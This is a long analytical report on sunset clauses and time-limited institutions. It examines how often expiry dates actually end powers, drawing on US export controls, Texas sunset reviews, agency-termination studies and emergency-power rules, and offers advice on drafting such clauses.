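# Sunset clauses and self-dissolving institutions: how often expiry actually binds

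## What a sunset is and what counts as a binding one

A sunset clause is a provision that ends a law, power or body on a set date, or when a set condition is met, unless someone renews it. Legislatures have put such clauses into tax laws, bankruptcy laws, emergency powers and the charters of public agencies, sometimes because they doubted a new policy or distrusted whoever would hold the power later. It is easy to check whether a law has expired but harder to check whether the power it granted has ended, as the history of American export controls shows.

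For decades after the Second World War, Congress let presidents restrict the export of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications, under statutes with end dates. The last of these, the Export Administration Act of 1979, expired for good in August 2001. Days earlier, President George W. Bush had signed an executive order (Federal Register, 2001) declaring a national emergency, on the grounds that unrestricted foreign access to American goods, with the Act expiring, threatened national security. The order took effect at midnight between 20 and 21 August and kept every regulation and licence issued under the old Act in force. The emergency statute took precedence on a few points, such as penalties, but exporters still needed the same licences as before.

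Bush was following precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) reports that Gerald Ford used a 1917 wartime statute to keep export controls in force when an earlier law lapsed in 1976, and that later presidents used a newer emergency law whenever Congress let the authority lapse in the 1980s and 1990s. From 1994 to 2018, the whole system depended on emergency powers, apart from one ten-month reauthorisation.

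An expiry is binding if the power actually ends and does not continue under another name or legal basis. By that test, none of the repeated expiries of the Act of 1979 was binding.

### How a sunset differs from a review or a repeal

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen reduces the formal difference between temporary and permanent laws to what happens if the legislature does not act. A permanent law stays in force until the legislature repeals it, while a temporary law lapses on its expiry date unless the legislature passes it again. This difference matters because bills are hard to pass. Supporters of a permanent law can keep it by blocking a repeal in one committee or chamber, but supporters of an expiring law have to win every vote that a new bill would need.

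A time-limited mandate applies the same default to an office or body. Its authority expires after a fixed term, though the organisation may survive with a new mandate or without one. Automatic dissolution also ends the body itself, so its staff, money and records have to be moved elsewhere.

A review date is weaker than any of these because it only requires someone to look at a rule again. Since 1998 the US Federal Communications Commission has had to review its telecommunications rules in every even-numbered year and consider whether competition has made them unnecessary, but a rule stays in force until the commission changes it. Repeal is also different from a sunset, since a legislature can repeal a law that has no end date or repeal one before its end date. Congress set the Bankruptcy Act of 1800 to expire after five years but repealed it after three, amid anger that it favoured merchants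 over farmers.

Ballotpedia's *Sunset provision* distinguishes a specific sunset, a clause inside one statute, from a general sunset law, which puts a state's agencies or programmes on a schedule of review and reauthorisation. How common sunsets appear to be depends on the definition. Gersen counts every statute with a clause limiting its own duration and finds that most of what Congress enacts is temporary. Ballotpedia, which is concerned with the states' general laws, describes Congress as using sunsets sparingly.

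### From Rome to Colorado

The best-known early time limit is that of the Roman dictator. In a crisis, a consul could name one man whose authority overrode that of the other magistrates. The history site Livius gives the traditional term as at most six months, half as long as a consul's. But some dictators stayed longer, and custom tied the office to the task more than to the calendar, since a dictator had to resign once he had completed the task. *Timeline of the Roman Dictatorship* attributes to the historian Mark Wilson a count of at least 85 dictatorships across three centuries. Most dictators on record gave up their powers quickly. They had limited means to hold on to them, because the consuls kept their offices and the dictator could not draw on the treasury without the Senate.

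The office then fell out of use for more than a century. Sulla revived it in 82 BC, after winning a civil war, and later resigned voluntarily. Caesar held it for eleven days in 49 BC, then took it for ten years in 46 and without a time limit in early 44. The title was the same, but by then the holder commanded more military force than anyone who might have told him to step down.

Temporary laws were routine in colonial America. Gersen notes that by the mid-1770s most colonial legislatures had standing committees to report on expiring laws that needed renewal. The US Constitution limits army appropriations to two years. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit, arguing that it would force Congress to debate the army again in public, with an opposition ready to raise the alarm.

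Jefferson made by far the most radical proposal in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of 6 September 1789. He started from the premise that the earth belongs to the living, so no generation may bind the next. To work out how long a generation lasts, he used a table of deaths compiled by the naturalist Buffon and imagined a society in which 23,994 people were born every year and lived to the ages in the table. Half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that every constitution and every law naturally expires at that age, and that enforcing one for longer was "an act of force, and not of right".

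Jefferson anticipated the reply that a later generation can always repeal laws it dislikes. He answered that repeal would be an equal safeguard only if the majority could always get its way without impediment. He argued that representation is unequal, factions capture the legislature and bribery corrupts it, so a law of limited duration is easier to manage than one that needs a repeal. Madison objected that nobody can say where one generation stops and the next begins, and that each expiry would bring lobbying and instability. Gersen agrees with Madison about generations but finds his claim about lobbying and instability much more open to challenge.

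General sunset laws arrived in the 1970s, when the campaign group Common Cause and other critics of bureaucracy wanted agencies to justify their existence regularly. Colorado passed the first in 1976, and Texas followed in 1977. Ballotpedia counts 35 states that eventually adopted one, while Gersen puts the figure at half the states. Enthusiasm faded quickly. Reviews required a lot of work from agencies and legislative committees, few agencies closed, and some states repealed their laws. Judge Guido Calabresi, whom Gersen quotes, concluded in 1982 that the laws had abolished only trivial regulations, which would probably have gone anyway.

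### Five outcomes

What happens to a power with an end date falls under one of five headings.

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ended | The power stops and nothing replaces it | The US ban on certain assault weapons, passed in 1994 for ten years, which Congress let lapse |
| Carried over | The text lapses and the substance continues | US export controls after August 2001 |
| Renewed | The power gets a further term | The national emergency of 2001, which presidents have extended every year |
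| Made permanent | The end date disappears | US export controls in 2018, when Congress passed a law with no expiry |
| Cut short | Force or a rival ends the power early | Caesar's dictatorship, which his assassins ended in 44 BC |

Only the first is a binding expiry. A power that is cut short also disappears, but not because of the clause. Early repeal by an ordinary vote, as with the Bankruptcy Act of 1800, counts as "ended" because the legislature that granted the power withdrew it.

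One law can pass through several of these outcomes. Congress created the independent counsel, a prosecutor for cases involving senior officials, in 1978 for five years, reauthorised the office several times and finally let it lapse. The renewal rate, which is the share of expiry dates at which a power is extended, is therefore different from the share of laws that eventually end. If Congress renews a law four times and then lets it lapse, the law has a renewal rate of 80 per cent even though it ended.

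The history of export controls also shows that expiry and renewal are poor measures on their own of whether a sunset binds. Congress renewed the Export Control Act of 1949 for almost twenty years with almost no amendments. In 1969, when the authority was again due to expire, Congress replaced the near-embargo on communist countries with a looser regime, made the government tell exporters why it had refused a licence, and required a report to Congress whenever the president restricted goods that buyers could get elsewhere. The Act of 1979 loosened the controls further. The authority lapsed for a long period after 1994, but the system continued to operate. Counting expiries as successes would make 1969 a failure and 1994 a success, although the 1969 end date gave Congress an occasion to narrow the power.

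Texas reviews agencies more systematically before renewing them. According to the Knee Center's *There Goes the Sun*, an agency first evaluates itself. The staff of a sunset commission then examine its costs and performance independently, and the commission holds public hearings before recommending that the legislature continue, reform or abolish the agency. If lawmakers do nothing, the agency closes. In the 2024–25 cycle the commission reviewed 13 bodies, and the legislature adopted three quarters of the commission's proposed changes to statutes and funding. An agency that survives this process is counted as "renewed", just like a law that Congress extended without review.

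Expectations of renewal also affect how much a temporary law is worth to its beneficiaries. In Gersen's simplest model, a law brings its beneficiary a benefit v each year, discounted by a factor δ for each year of delay. A permanent law is then worth v/(1 − δ), or 20v if δ is 0.95. At the same δ, a five-year law that is certain to end is worth about 4.5v. Gersen adds that real laws have some chance of extension. If that chance is 90 per cent at every expiry, the five-year law is worth about 15v, three quarters as much as the permanent one, and its beneficiaries have nearly as much reason to fight for it as they would for a permanent law.

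### The commitment problem

An end date is a promise about what someone will do later, and the person who makes it may want something else by then. Suppose a council asks for sweeping powers for ten years, and its members sincerely intend to hand them back. At the start they need other people's consent, and a promise to leave helps them get it while requiring little of them at the time. Ten years on, the council has employees whose jobs depend on it and clients who would be worse off if it closed. It may also have money, information or armed force that its former equals lack.

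A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because breaking it later would be impossible or too damaging to whoever made it. Good intentions at the outset are not enough. The council's promise to dissolve holds if, on the expiry date, the penalty others can impose for breaking it is larger than what the council gains by staying. The sizes of the penalty and the gain on the day of signing are irrelevant, and years in office tend to raise the gain and lower the penalty.

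A sunset helps because the holder of a power must win a vote to keep it, instead of opponents having to win a vote to remove it. Hamilton thought this was a strong protection because a coalition against the public interest is harder to hold together year after year than to assemble once. Gersen finds this assumption plausible but unproven. Legislators may pass a measure more readily because it is temporary, and then scrutinize its renewal less than they would a new law.

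The protection also fails if the holder of the power can renew it alone. The emergency that Bush declared in 2001 has its own sunset. Under the National Emergencies Act, it ends on each anniversary unless the president, who also holds the power, publishes a notice of continuation in the preceding 90 days. The 2018 export law did not end the emergency. President Trump (2025), in *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations*, extended it for another year because a few sanctions provisions left over from the Act of 1979 still depend on emergency powers. The U.S. House of Representatives (2026) printed the next continuation, under the same title, in August 2026, which was the twenty-fifth renewal in twenty-five years.

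A sunset that nobody can override takes effect even when ending the law or institution has become a mistake. The export law of 1949, for example, was due to lapse in 1951, and by then the Korean War had begun. Whoever designs a sunset therefore has to decide whether ending something too early would be worse than keeping it too long.

### The long reflection and its guardian

The commitment problem would be worst for a body with no equals, and a proposal from moral philosophy may require one. Toby Ord and William MacAskill have argued that once humanity is reasonably safe from destroying itself, it should take time to work out what is of value before settling its future, a period they call the long reflection. In *The Precipice*, excerpted in *What is existential security*, Ord makes it the second of three phases, between reaching safety and achieving humanity's potential. In a 2018 interview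 quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years while keeping as many options open as possible. Other estimates of its length in the EA Forum's *Long reflection* range from centuries to millions of years. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the idea as one version of a broader aim, which is to reach a state of society from which a very good future is within reach. A deliberative pause is a period in which humanity holds back from irreversible steps with advanced AI in order to decide what it wants, and its guardian is the body given the power to enforce it.

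That power might have to be very large. The economist Robin Hanson, in an essay excerpted in *Robin Hanson on the long reflection*, points out that small local choices routinely add up, within a few decades, to changes that are too difficult to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a nuclear war. Some people who worry about existential risk therefore want power concentrated until the danger has passed. MacAskill told Wiblin (2026), in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, that this view is not insane, but he rejects it, partly because people with total power are less likely to reflect well on their values. Nobody knows how long the reflection should last, so the guardian's mandate has no obvious end date. Even if it had one, a guardian able to restrain everyone else could ignore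 it. If the guardian stayed in power, its rule could become one of the irreversible steps that the pause is meant to prevent.

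## How often agencies, laws and organisations with end dates have ended

A base rate, the share of similar cases that ended, is a starting point for judging whether a promised ending will happen. Calculating it requires choosing a population, a follow-up period and a rule for what counts as an end. Nobody appears to have counted every power that carried an end date, so the evidence comes from narrower groups, such as state agencies under sunset laws and international organisations. The rates range from 7 to 90 per cent, and much of that spread comes from what researchers chose to count.

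### Texas, counted two ways

Texas has completed 603 sunset reviews of agencies and programmes since 1977, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025). The state abolished 42 agencies and programmes and consolidated another 54. In the other 507 cases, or 84 per cent, the agency or programme carried on. A bill that keeps an agency open usually gives it another 12 years, though the governor can veto the bill. An abolished agency has up to a year to wind up its business.

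The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists the 54 as "abolished and transferred or consolidated", meaning that the organisation closed but another body took over its work. If these count as endings, the Texas rate is 96 in 603, or 16 per cent. Excluding them, because a binding expiry must end the power itself, lowers the rate to 42 in 603, or 7 per cent.

The Texas Lottery Commission is a recent example of an agency that expired while its work continued. Reviewers found that it had played a passive role in critical functions and had no clear vision for its future. In 2025 the legislature declined to pass a bill continuing it, and it closed on 1 September, as the sunset law provides. By then lawmakers had passed another bill that moved the state lottery and charitable bingo regulation to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, and gave the lottery a new end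 date in 2029.

The rate of endings also depends on the denominator. The 603 are reviews, so an agency reviewed three times counts three times. Some bodies, including river authorities and agencies created by the state constitution, are reviewed with no risk of abolition. In the 2024–25 cycle, this applied to nine of 12 bodies, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Compliance Report* (2025), though the commission elsewhere counts 13 bodies. Only the Lottery Commission ended, which was 8 per cent of the 12 bodies reviewed but 33 per cent of the three that faced expiry. The lottery itself continued, so the rate of binding expiry was zero.

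### The other states

Thirty-six states adopted sunset laws between 1976 and 1981, and 12 later suspended or repealed them, according to Daniels's *Termination, Innovation and the American States* (1994). Most closures came early. States had terminated 271 boards and agencies by 1982, and only 325 in total by January 1989. Closures also did little to shrink government where legislatures kept creating new bodies. Florida, for example, ended 90 agencies under its sunset law but set up 104.

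Some states gave up on sunset review after using it to end many bodies, including 50 in Illinois, 29 in Connecticut and 28 in Arkansas. Except for Illinois, the states that dropped out tended to have weak legislatures, where part-time members with few staff struggled to complete the reviews.

Nevada was among the 12, and in 2011 it set up a new Sunset Subcommittee. According to the Council of State Governments' 2023 survey, *Summary of Sunset Legislation*, the subcommittee reviews each board at least once every ten years and recommends whether to keep it. Closing a board then takes further legislation, so a board survives if nobody acts. Another state in the survey also still calls its review process "sunset", though it ended automatic six-year expiry in 1992 and now has to pass a bill to close an agency.

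This loose usage affects how many states seem to have sunset laws. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) finds only three states that never had a sunset law, but it counts states that merely attach end dates to particular bills. It also reports the results of 505 reviews in 11 states between 2005 and 2014. Legislatures let 104 boards or laws end, or 21 per cent. Ohio accounts for 79 of those endings, because it reviews an unusually large number of small boards and ad hoc committees. Without Ohio, the share falls to 11 per cent. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware ended nothing in 48 reviews. Texas ended 14 in 79, or 18 per cent, which is close to the higher of its two long-run rates and suggests that these figures include mergers.

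Most reviews end in renewal, and critics have dismissed them as a formality. According to *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, a thesis in law and economics, legislatures "simply rubber-stamped" most of the sunset legislation of that era for extension. That judgement is probably too harsh for the later reviews. Baugus and Bose looked at 15 reports from several states, a sample they call unscientific. Seven led to renewal with significant changes or recommendations, five to renewal without them, two to abolition and one to a deferred decision.

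### How long agencies last without a sunset law

A closure rate of 7 or 16 per cent means little unless we know how often agencies without an expiry date close. For a long time, the standard view was that they almost never do. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) compared the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 with those there in 1973, and found that 27 had closed. Later authors report this as 6 per cent or as 15 per cent. The 6 per cent figure divides the 27 closures by all 421 agencies in the study, many of which did not exist in 1923. The 15 per cent figure divides them by the agencies that were there in 1923, so it is the better guide to survival over fifty years.

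In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) found that 251 of the 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the close of 1997, a far higher share than Kaufman found. Lewis gives this share as 62 per cent, but it is 59 per cent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. The gap between the two studies is even wider on an annual basis. Kaufman's 15 per cent over fifty years is a risk of about 0.3 per cent a year. Lewis's agencies existed for a combined 6,550 years, so 251 endings is a risk of 3.8 per cent a year.

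Part of the explanation is that Kaufman compared only two years, 1923 and 1973, so he missed any agency that was created and abolished between them. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, traced 63 federal bodies created during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, between 1933 and 1936. More than half lasted no longer than 12 years, so Kaufman's comparison would miss all of those. Kaufman also left out independent agencies, which may be less secure than those inside a cabinet department, and many of the agencies he included performed core functions of the state.

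The 59 per cent figure also depends partly on how Lewis defines termination. He counts an agency as terminated if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions changed while some of its staff and work survived. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the remaining functions. In the same year it eliminated the Bureau of Mines, along with its personnel and most of its work. Lewis counts both as terminations, though only the closure of the Bureau of Mines comes close to a binding end. He acknowledges that functions usually move elsewhere, so the share of powers that ended must be well below 59 per cent.

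A comparison of federal and Texas agencies gives no sign that agencies under a sunset law close unusually often. If Lewis's annual risk were constant, about 37 per cent of federal agencies would end in any 12-year period. Texas, which typically renews agencies for 12 years, ends or merges 16 per cent at review. However, the two groups differ in many ways, and the Texas count leaves out agencies that the legislature closed between reviews.

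Most agencies that were meant to be temporary from the start closed. Lewis marks these separately, citing the Resolution Trust Corporation, which sold the assets of failed savings banks, as an example. Subtracting his results without temporary agencies from his full results leaves 20 temporary agencies, 18 of which had ended by 1997, compared with 58 per cent of the other 403. After adjusting for politics, war and other factors, a temporary agency was about 3.7 times as likely as other agencies to end in a given year. The sample is small, and these agencies also had tasks that could be finished, so the time limit may not be why they closed.

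An agency's risk of ending was about 67 per cent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office at its creation. An agency that Congress had created by statute was about half as likely to end as one that rested on executive action. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the risk does not rise or fall steadily with age, contrary to an old rule of thumb that agencies become safer the longer they live. They argue that politicians close an agency only after they have had time to learn how it performs.

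### International organisations that die and those that linger

In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) found that 218 of the 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, or 39 per cent, have died, despite such organisations' reputation for permanence. In an older dataset, which followed a slightly smaller group for ten years less, the figure was 34 per cent.

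These deaths include formal dissolutions and expired treaties, but also organisations destroyed by war between their members. In a follow-up study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni identifies external shocks as a leading cause of death. In this report's terms, many of these organisations were cut short, so the 39 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how often states close an organisation because its agreed time is up.

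American export controls continued after the law behind them expired, whereas some organisations still exist on paper but do little. Julia Gray (2018) examined whether international economic organisations were still working towards their mandates and found that only about half were functioning. The rest were dead or "zombies", which keep up some activity without making progress. Counting only formal dissolutions would classify the zombies as survivors.

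### Money after the authorisation expires

The largest collection of expired end dates is in federal spending programmes. Congress often passes a law authorising appropriations for a programme, to show its spending committees how much money lawmakers intend for it. Many of these authorisations last a fixed number of years. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026), 1,447 had expired before the 2026 fiscal year began, and another 308 were due to expire before it ended. Congress still provided $494 billion that year for activities linked to 512 of the 1,447.

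The expiry has so little effect because the authorisation is guidance about funding. A separate law usually creates the agency or programme and gives it its powers, and that law stays in force. Under House and Senate rules, a member's objection can stop consideration of an appropriation that lacks a current authorisation, but Congress has often waived those rules.

In the Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024*, 49 per cent of the expired authorisations had run out at least a decade earlier, and the oldest dated from 1980. Twenty-four laws accounted for $470 billion of the $516 billion appropriated that year for activities whose authorisations had expired. The office listed 1,108 expired authorisations in its report for fiscal year 2023, 1,264 in 2024 and 1,447 in 2026, although it warns that comparisons between years show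 only broad trends.

At least 35 per cent of the authorisations that had expired by 2026 were still funded. The other 65 per cent cannot all be counted as ended, because the office records funding only where it can trace a clear link in the text or history of a spending law. The list also leaves out authorisations that Congress renewed on time. It shows that funding continued after hundreds of authorisations expired, but it cannot be used to calculate the share of all expiry dates that ended funding.

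### Do sunset laws make states richer?

In 2025, Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt gave a much more optimistic assessment of sunset laws in *An Iridescent Sunset*, published in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics*. Jones works at the company Vulcan Technologies, and Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, a think tank that campaigns for policy changes in the states. They studied economic output in US states from 1963 to 2022 using two methods. Difference-in-differences compares the change in output in states that adopted a sunset law with the change over the same years in states that had not. The synthetic control method uses a weighted mix of other states, chosen to resemble the adopting state before its law passed, to estimate what would have happened without the law.

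The main result, as the Cicero Institute's *New Research* summarises it, is that laws putting agencies on an expiry schedule raise real GDP per person by roughly 27 to 60 per cent over time. Quandt's own summary for the Archbridge Institute, another think tank, gives a gain of 27 per cent, or about $9,000 per person, within ten years of adoption. Quandt and Jones think sunset laws produce a one-time gain by removing a backlog of low-value agencies and rules.

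These numbers are too large to believe. A 27 per cent gain over ten years requires about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year. American output per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year over the long run, so a sunset law would have had to more than double a state's growth rate for a decade. Most states adopted such laws within six years of each other, and a boom that large would have been hard to miss in the national figures.

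The savings that states report are also tiny by comparison. Texas has one of the most active programmes in the country, and its commission claims $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985. That is about $35 over forty years for each person now living in Texas. Reviews may help the economy in other ways, such as by removing barriers to work. Texas recently scrapped 68 types of licence, registration and permit held by more than 100,000 businesses and individuals. Still, it is hard to see how this adds up to thousands of dollars per person. Baugus and Bose also cite a 2009 dissertation by Jonathan Waller, which found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws.

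More likely, the adopting states differed from the others in ways the methods did not fully correct for. Alaska, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Texas all adopted sunset laws in 1976 or 1977, shortly before oil prices soared. Quandt reports that the gains taper off about five years after adoption, roughly when the oil boom faded. He also reports small or even negative effects in some groups of adopting states, and a considerably smaller average when the analysis leaves out states without a good match. Oil may not explain the whole result, but the pattern is what one would expect if a few unusual states accounted for it.

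The study's findings on expiring rules are more modest. Under a system Tennessee adopted in 1991, agency rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. Jones and Quandt estimate that Tennessee's GDP per person ended up about $3,000 above that of its synthetic control. Results for New Hampshire and Utah were positive but inconclusive, and Idaho's experience was too recent to assess fully. In 2019 Idaho's legislature adjourned without passing its usual bill to extend the state's administrative rules, so the entire code lapsed. Governor Brad Little reissued most of it but dropped parts he considered outdated. With only one clear success among so few states, Tennessee's result could easily be due to chance.

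In Tennessee, an agency cannot save its own rule from expiring. In another state that the Council of State Governments surveyed, regulations expire after seven years unless the agency files a letter certifying that it has reviewed them. We would need to know what share of rules lapse, and how many of those return in another form, to tell whether either system binds. GDP doesn't measure this, since a state could grow quickly while renewing every rule, or let hundreds lapse with no visible effect on output.

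### Who gets an end date

The main counts of organisations differ in almost every respect:

| Population | Period | What counts as an end | Share ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas reviews (Sunset Advisory Commission) | 1977–2025 | Abolished outright | 7% of 603 |
| The same Texas reviews | 1977–2025 | Abolished or consolidated | 16% of 603 |
| Reviews in 11 states (Baugus and Bose) | 2005–2014 | Board or law eliminated | 21% of 505 |
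| Agencies in US executive departments in 1923 (Kaufman) | 1923–1973 | Gone by 1973 | 15% |
| New US federal agencies (Lewis) | 1946–1997 | Closed, or changed name, location and functions | 59% of 426 |
| Temporary agencies among them (Lewis) | 1946–1997 | As above | 90% of 20 |
| New Deal bodies (Boin and colleagues) | 1933–2007 | Abolished, merged or split | 75% of 63 |
| International organisations founded 1815–2005 (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni) | 1815–2015 | Ceased to exist | 39% of 561 |

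The most useful row for someone designing a new body is the one that most resembles it, but even a close match can mislead, because legislatures often assign end dates to things that hardly matter. Many of Ohio's ad hoc committees, for example, would probably have stopped meeting without the sunset law. The raw rate counts such closures as successes, which makes end dates look more effective than they are.

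Selection can also lower the rate. Legislators may insist on an end date because a power is controversial, and its supporters may accept one to get the bill passed. Those supporters are usually still around when the date arrives, and they have a reason to fight for renewal. A low rate of ending among such powers therefore reflects the strength of their backers, and the same clause might well end a body that nobody was determined to keep. General sunset laws lower the rate further by covering agencies that no legislature would close. Texas, for example, reviewed its prison department in the 2024–25 cycle, although the state was never likely to stop running prisons.

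The best way to reduce the problem is to compare bodies that began in similar circumstances, some with an end date and some without. The New Deal study comes closest, since all 63 bodies date from the same economic crisis, the same president and a Congress under the same party. The 11 with a sunset clause lasted 21.6 years on average, against 29.8 years for the 52 without one. This 8.2-year difference is substantial, but it rests on only 11 bodies and does not adjust for what the bodies did. Other features were associated with larger differences. Bodies created by executive or departmental order lasted 8.5 years on average, and those set up to provide Depression relief lasted 8.1.

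## Drafting the clause

Counts of closures put all sunset clauses in one category, although their wording varies a good deal. If lawmakers do nothing, an agency in Texas closes but a board in Nevada survives. A drafter has to settle what expires, whether a date or a condition triggers it, how long the term is, what happens by default, who can renew and how often, what review comes first, and whether anything may continue after expiry. A gap in any of these can keep a power in force.

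### What expires

An end date can apply to a power, to the body that holds it, to the body's budget, or to the orders it has already made. It is easiest to verify that a body has ended, but the legislature can give its duties to someone else, as Texas did with its lottery. If only the budget ends, the legal power remains, and anyone who finds other money can use it. Congress has also kept funding hundreds of programmes after their authorisations ran out.

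A sunset clause comes closest to binding when it ends the power itself. It still fails if another statute grants much the same power, as happened with American export controls, or if lawmakers copy the expiring powers into ordinary law. Johnson describes in *Permanent Emergency* how France's parliament did this in 2017, making several emergency powers permanent just before a two-year state of emergency ended. These included the power to restrict people's movements without a warrant.

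The clause needs to address orders already made separately, or officials can argue that an order issued the day before expiry remains valid indefinitely. Section 37 of South Africa's constitution, which appears in ICT Policy Africa's *Chapter 2*, closes this gap by applying the time limit on a state of emergency to "any legislation enacted or other action taken in consequence of that declaration".

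A weaker kind of sunset ends a rule's protection from amendment but leaves the rule in force. Suber's *Amendment by Sunset Clause* gives the example of the US Constitution, which until 1808 barred any amendment of its provisions on importing slaves and on certain taxes. After that date the provisions were still valid, but Congress and the states could amend them. A drafter who cannot get agreement to end a power might still get agreement on a date after which it becomes easier to change.

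### A date or a condition

A fixed date is easy to check, but the drafter has to guess how long the problem will last. An expiry condition can adapt to events. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, find both in the laws Congress passed early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Some provisions ended on 30 September 2020, and others lasted until the national emergency ended. Suber notes an older condition that would have voided an entire constitution, New Jersey's of 1776, if the colonies had reconciled with England.

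When a power expires on a condition, someone has to decide whether the condition has been met, and that is often the holder of the power. The condition can also create a reason to avoid meeting it. Israel has been under a state of emergency since 1948, and Johnson reports that one justification for extending it is that other directives are valid only during an emergency. A backstop date reduces both problems because the power ends on that date or when the condition is met, whichever comes first.

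Underhill and Ayres suggest clauses under which a law lapses unless an evaluation finds that it works. A good evaluation can either permit renewal, in which case supporters still have to win a vote, or renew the law automatically, in which case opponents have to pass a repeal to end it. Automatic renewal protects a successful law from gridlock but gives the law's beneficiaries a strong reason to influence the evaluators.

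### How long the term should be

State sunset laws typically set terms of four to twelve years, according to Baugus and Bose. A short term gives the legislature more chances to end a power but takes up more of its time. Gersen argues that opponents of a three-year law have little reason to fight for its repeal in the second year, because blocking its renewal a year later will take less effort. With a ten-year law, supporters and opponents should at first act as though it were permanent.

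A law passed after a disaster or an attack needs a term long enough for the alarm to fade, or lawmakers will vote on renewal in the same mood in which they passed it. But a term can also be too short for the policy to work. Underhill and Ayres mention tax credits for renewable energy, where the prospect of expiry may put off investors whose projects take years to pay back.

The date should also suit the political calendar. Congress set the Sedition Act of 1798, which made some criticism of the government a crime, to expire on 3 March 1801, as John Adams's presidency ended. His successor would have needed a new law to keep using it. The Bankruptcy Act of 1800 was to last five years and then until the end of the next session of Congress, so Congress would have a chance to renew it before it lapsed.

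### The default and the veto

In the First Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued for putting an end date on a law taxing imports. Without one, he said, the president or a single house could block its repeal. A simple model shows how much this matters. It has a one-chamber legislature and an executive who can veto bills, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes. Everyone votes, and legislators who want a power to continue vote against its repeal and for its renewal. The table gives the share of legislators who must support the power for it to survive.

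| Type of law | Executive wants to keep the power | Executive wants to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | More than 1/3 | At least 1/2 |
| Expires unless the legislature renews it | More than 1/2 | At least 2/3 |
| Expires unless the executive renews it | More than 1/3 | At least 2/3 |

An executive who likes a permanent power can veto its repeal, so the power survives if just over a third of legislators support it, or 34 in a chamber of 100. With a sunset clause, the power expires unless 51 members vote to renew it. The clause therefore changes the result when support lies between a third and a half. If the executive opposes the power and would veto its renewal, the clause changes the result when support lies between a half and two thirds.

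A second chamber makes the difference larger, because supporters of an expiring law need the required share in both chambers, while supporters of a permanent law need it in only one.

An executive who can renew a power alone has the same protection as under a permanent law. A US president is in this position under the National Emergencies Act. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposes that an emergency should lapse after about 20 days unless Congress approves it, and that each one-year renewal should require another vote.

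The default also affects bargaining over the scope of the power. Suppose a power now stands at 10 on a scale where 0 means no power. The executive wants to keep it at 10, and the legislature would prefer 4. If the law is permanent, the executive can veto a bill that cuts the power to 4, and the power stays at 10. If the law is about to expire, the legislature can offer a renewal at 4, and a veto leaves the executive with 0. Baugus and Bose explain state sunset reviews in much this way. Many state legislatures sit part-time and know less than the executive about what agencies do, and the threat of closure gives them influence they would otherwise lack. If the threat works, the agency changes and the legislature renews it.

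This advantage disappears if the legislature fears the lapse more than the executive does. The executive can then reject every offer below 10 and wait for the legislature to concede as the deadline approaches.

### Who can renew, and how often

South Africa's rules for a state of emergency make renewal harder as time passes. A declaration lasts 21 days at most unless the National Assembly extends it, for no more than three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of all members, and every later one needs at least 60 per cent. The Assembly must hold a public debate before each vote.

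These rules apply only if the government declares a state of emergency. During the pandemic it instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which a minister could extend without those votes. P. J. Groenewald, an opposition politician, introduced a private member's bill to apply the same 21-day limit and 60 per cent threshold to states of disaster (South African government, 2021).

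The effect of a renewal rule depends on how likely each renewal is. If a power has the same chance r of renewal at every expiry date, it survives n dates with probability rⁿ. With terms of T years, it lasts T + rT + r²T + … = T/(1 − r) years on average.

A power with five-year terms and a renewal rate of 90 per cent has a 59 per cent chance of surviving five expiry dates. Such powers last 50 years on average, but a few very long-lived ones raise that average, and slightly more than half end within 35 years. The next table compares this case with others that also have five-year terms.

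| Chance of renewal | Survives five expiry dates | Average life |
|---|---|---|
| 50% at every date | 3% | 10 years |
| 90% at every date | 59% | 50 years |
| 95% at every date | 77% | 100 years |
| 90% at the first date, 60% after that | 12% | 16 years |
| 90%, with at most two renewals | 0% | 14 years |

At high renewal rates, small changes have a large effect on a power's average life, which doubles when the rate rises from 90 to 95 per cent. The fourth row represents a rising majority, on the assumption that a tougher threshold cuts the chance of renewal to 60 per cent. The real effect would depend on how divided the legislature is. For example, a 60 per cent voting threshold would have no effect if 70 per cent of members always supported the power.

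A cap on renewals gives the most predictable ending, but it applies even if the power is still needed. It also works only if nobody can lift it. If lawmakers have an even chance of scrapping the two-renewal cap when it takes effect, and renewals then continue at 90 per cent, the average life rises from 14 years to about 34.

In Texas, 84 per cent of sunset reviews have left the agency or programme in place, and the usual term is 12 years. If that rate stayed constant, agencies and programmes would last about 75 years on average. Counting only outright abolitions as endings raises the average to about 170 years. Both figures are rough, partly because some of the reviews could not have led to abolition.

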